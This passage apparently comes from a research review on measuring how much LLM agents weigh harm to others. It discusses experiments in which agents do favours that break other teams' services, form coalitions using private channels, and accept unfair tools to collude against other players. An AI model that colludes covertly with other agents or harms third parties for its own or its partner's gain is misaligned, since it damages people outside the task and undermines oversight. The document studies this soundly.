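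The reports changed no payoffs, yet they reduced harmful favours almost as much as the penalty did. This again suggests that the agents had lacked information, and perhaps that they had some concern for the other teams once they knew about them. However, the reports came with an instruction to take failures affecting other teams into account, so the agents may only have been following it. The two approaches differed more in how often agents helped. Agents did fewer favours under the penalty, when they could lose points for a mistake and still gained nothing by helping, and more favours with the reports.

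In most of the 34 harmful favours that remained under the penalty, the helper probably did not foresee the damage. Each favour lost the helper points, and doing it carefully would have avoided the loss. With ω at zero or above, an agent that foresaw the damage had no reason to cause it except to save effort.

Removing the careful alternative is the smallest change that would allow an estimate of ω. Choudhury and colleagues define cases without this alternative as *conflicting*, but their benchmark has none. The prompt would state how many points the requester gains and how many the other team loses, and the experimenter would vary the two amounts independently, with no penalty. Because the helper has nothing at stake, its choices would trade a colleague's points against an outsider's. The twins already provide the cases with no harm.

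### A coalition inside a team

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studies small coalitions within teams that are supposed to cooperate. In one task, six agents each claim a ticket from a shared list of software jobs. The team's score rises with the number and importance of the tickets claimed, and falls with the agents' costs and with duplicate claims. Each agent's costs are private and depend on its skills. Two agents form the coalition and can have a private channel. The other four are not strictly outsiders because they can also act, and their losses depend partly on how well they respond.

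The study has two main measures of what agents do:

- *Overall regret* is the best total reward the team could have achieved minus the total it did achieve.
- *Coalition advantage* is the average regret of the other agents minus the average regret of the coalition's members. An agent's regret is the most it could have earned by changing only its own choice, minus what it earned.

The researchers describe a coalition's objective as (1 − λ) times the team's reward plus λ times the coalition's reward. Because the team's reward already includes the coalition members' rewards, those have a total weight of 1, and everyone else's have a weight of ω = 1 − λ. But the researchers set λ only loosely, through the wording of prompts, and did not fit it to the agents' choices.

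Neither measure can replace that fit. If the best total is what the team would earn without a coalition, overall regret equals the harm to the others, H, minus the coalition's gain, G. A regret of 4 could come from a gain of 2 and a harm of 6, which a coalition accepts only if its ω is below about 0.33, or from a gain of 20 and a harm of 24, which it accepts at any ω up to about 0.83.

Similarly, coalition advantage doesn't distinguish members' gains from outsiders' losses. It can rise by 3 because both members do 3 points better and nobody else is affected, or because the other four agents each do 3 points worse and the members gain nothing. It can also fail to reflect harm. Suppose a member takes the ticket that suited another agent best, and duplicate claims carry a heavy penalty. If the other agent then picks the best ticket left, its regret is zero even though it is worse off.

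Nakamura and colleagues tested prompts that pressed the coalition's interest increasingly hard, using six agents running on Kimi K2. A simple instruction to maximise the coalition's joint reward raised coalition advantage more than instructions that also encouraged deception and manipulation. Poor planning is a better explanation for this than concern for outsiders, since coalition members passed over tickets that would have suited them better even when the coalition chose first. Anyone who estimated ω from coalition advantage would mistake this poor planning for restraint and conclude that the most ruthless prompts had made the agents kinder.

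The harm a coalition causes also depends on its opportunities. In a hospital task, coalitions told to maximise their own reward usually gained an advantage without raising overall regret if one member controlled the shared supplies. Coalitions without such a member were less effective and sometimes raised overall regret well above its usual level. This difference is not evidence of how much the members cared about outsiders.

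The researchers also gave pairs of agents a private channel without telling them to favour each other, and compared nineteen models with and without it. A language model rated the messages for collusion on a scale from 0 to 5, and its ratings were 0.51 higher with the channel. Coalition advantage rose by 0.31 on average, with a 95% interval from −0.52 to 1.19, so the channel may have had no effect on it. An estimate of how much these agents value outsiders could therefore be quite different if it were based on their messages rather than their actions.

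The study varied instructions, communication and the coalition's opportunities. Ticket costs differed at random between runs, so G, H and each agent's own gain also varied, but nobody controlled these amounts or told the agents what they were. To estimate ω, an experimenter could let one coalition member choose first and assign the remaining tickets by a fixed rule. The prompt would list what each choice earns the agent, its partner and the other four, and would not tell the agent to favour the coalition. Because the random costs would produce many different combinations of these earnings, a logistic model could estimate a separate coefficient for each party.

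### An unfair advantage for two players

Zeng and Rudzicz use a definition of collusion that Foxabbott and colleagues proposed in 2023, based on the payoffs players actually receive. It compares the players' joint behaviour with a baseline. The behaviour is *weakly collusive* if there are at least two colluders and at least one victim, and every colluder has a higher expected payoff than under the baseline while every victim has a lower one. *Strong collusion* also requires both the joint behaviour and the baseline to be Nash equilibria.

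Under this definition, agents can collude without intending or foreseeing any harm, and whatever the size of the gain or harm. For example, a pair that gains 10 points while others lose 1 is colluding, even though an agent maximising total welfare would do the same. Knowing only that an action is collusive therefore gives no upper limit on ω, unless the harm is also known to exceed the gain.

The researchers offered agents a private channel or private strategic hints in two four-player games. One is a bluffing card game. In the other, players collect apples that stop growing unless someone cleans a river, and they can briefly freeze one another. An agent that accepts the offer chooses a partner, who must also agree. Small open models played both games, and the table shows their average scores per game before and after two of them began using the channel or hints.

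| Game and tool | The two members | The two others |
|---|---|---|
| Bluffing, private channel | 10.3 → 31.8 | 3.0 → 3.1 |
| Bluffing, hints | 11.9 → 21.9 | 2.4 → 3.1 |
| Apples, private channel | 6.8 → 5.9 | 5.5 → 0.3 |
| Apples, hints | 6.4 → 6.6 | 6.2 → 0.1 |

Zeng and Rudzicz argue that both games meet the definition of weak collusion, but each seems to meet only half of it. In the bluffing game, they note that the others scored 3.1 with the private channel and 3.9 in runs without any tool, but the same gap existed before the members got the channel. In the apple game, the others lost nearly everything, while the members' scores did not change significantly. Zeng and Rudzicz point out that the members' cumulative scores were higher than in runs without a tool, but these members were already slightly ahead before they got it.

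Given the realised payoffs, even an agent that maximises total welfare would therefore take the tool in the bluffing game, whereas an agent that maximises its coalition's payoff would have little reason to take it in the apple game. Pairs still formed in both games, which is unsurprising because the offers did not state any amounts.

When the offers stated no amounts, their wording and the type of tool had a large effect on acceptance. Most of the twelve original models accepted even when the offer called the tool unfair. Four newer models were also tested. With the tool described as unfair, GPT-5.6 Sol accepted the channel 6% of the time and the hints 68%, while Claude Opus 5 always accepted the channel and never the hints. All four always accepted the channel when the description was neutral. Removing the instruction to maximise survival and points reduced GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hints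 from 100% to 14% but left its acceptance of the channel at 100%. This changed how much the agent was told to value its own gain, but the gain itself stayed the same.

A control condition offered useful tools that were available to every player, so accepting one was close to harmless. Qwen2.5-72B accepted these tools every time and refused both unfair ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every tool, including those available to everyone, so its refusal of the unfair tools is poor evidence of a high ω.

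To estimate ω, the experimenter could state in the offer how much each player would gain or lose. For example, the agent and its partner might gain 4 points each while the other two players lose 8 each. The experimenter would vary these amounts but keep the same neutral wording, and would have the tool transfer the points directly so that the stated amounts are true.

### Harm that the agent did not foresee

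An agent can only weigh a harm that it expects. If it thinks the harm will occur with probability q, it acts when G exceeds ωqH, so its choices depend on ω and q only through their product. With a gain of 10 and a harm of 40, an agent with an ω of 1 that sees a 10% chance of harm counts the harm as 4 and goes ahead. An agent with an ω of 0.1 that is certain of the harm also counts it as 4 and makes the same choice.

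If the prompt states the harm and the agent believes it, q is 1 and the two agents behave differently:

| Agent | Harm not stated | Harm stated |
|---|---|---|
| ω = 1, expects harm | declines | declines |
| ω = 1, sees a 10% chance of harm | goes ahead | declines |
| ω = 0.1, expects harm | goes ahead | goes ahead |

The reports in the coding experiment only approximated this test, because they described damage from earlier tasks. The agent still had to work out whether its next change would cause more. In a cleaner version, the agent would be told which service the proposed change will break and how many points that service's team will lose.

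Zeng and Rudzicz came closer in an experiment that offered the private channel ten times in one conversation, with growing ethical pressure. In the fourth offer, they told the agent that other players' scores fall by more than 80% when someone uses the channel. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 accepted all ten offers. Ignorance of the harm is a weak explanation for their acceptances from the fourth offer on, though they may have doubted the figure or kept accepting for consistency. GPT-4.1's acceptance rate fell to 40% by the last offer, but other offers described the channel as unfair or compared it to cheating, so the effect of the 80% figure is unclear. The offers also didn't specify how much the agent would gain.

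Stating the harm may lead the agent to suspect a test or to read the statement as a hint that it should refuse. The experimenter can instead leave the task unchanged, give a fresh copy of the agent the same files and proposed change, and ask which services will break and how likely that is. In the coding tasks, hidden tests provide the correct answer. The forecast can then replace q in the fitted model, so that the estimate of ω no longer reflects the agent's ignorance of the harm.

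If an agent is asked how its action will affect other teams and predicts no harm, that is good evidence that it did not see the problem. A correct prediction is harder to interpret, because the question directs the agent's attention to other teams, which it may not have considered while working on its task. Stating the harm in the original task helps to show whether the agent had considered it. If the agent then stops taking the harmful action, it had probably overlooked the harm.

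Varying H can also help show whether an agent is overlooking harm. An agent that misses the harm in 40% of tasks, and avoids any large harm it notices, will go ahead 40% of the time whether the harm is 50 or 500. The basic logistic model has no term for overlooked harm, so a researcher using it would mistake this flat response for a weak reaction to harm and underestimate ω. The researcher can add a probability of overlooking the harm, much like the lapses in the model that Abels and colleagues fitted. This probability may fall as H grows, since larger harms are often easier to notice.

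An agent can be at fault for harm it didn't foresee. The agents in the coding tasks could read every file, so a helper could have checked which services used a shared setting before changing it. Only an agent that cares about other teams has a reason to spend a turn on this. An experimenter could record whether the agent checks, then vary the number of turns checking takes. An agent that always refuses to cause harm it is told about, but never checks for other harm, would get a high ω in a choice test and still break other teams' services at work.
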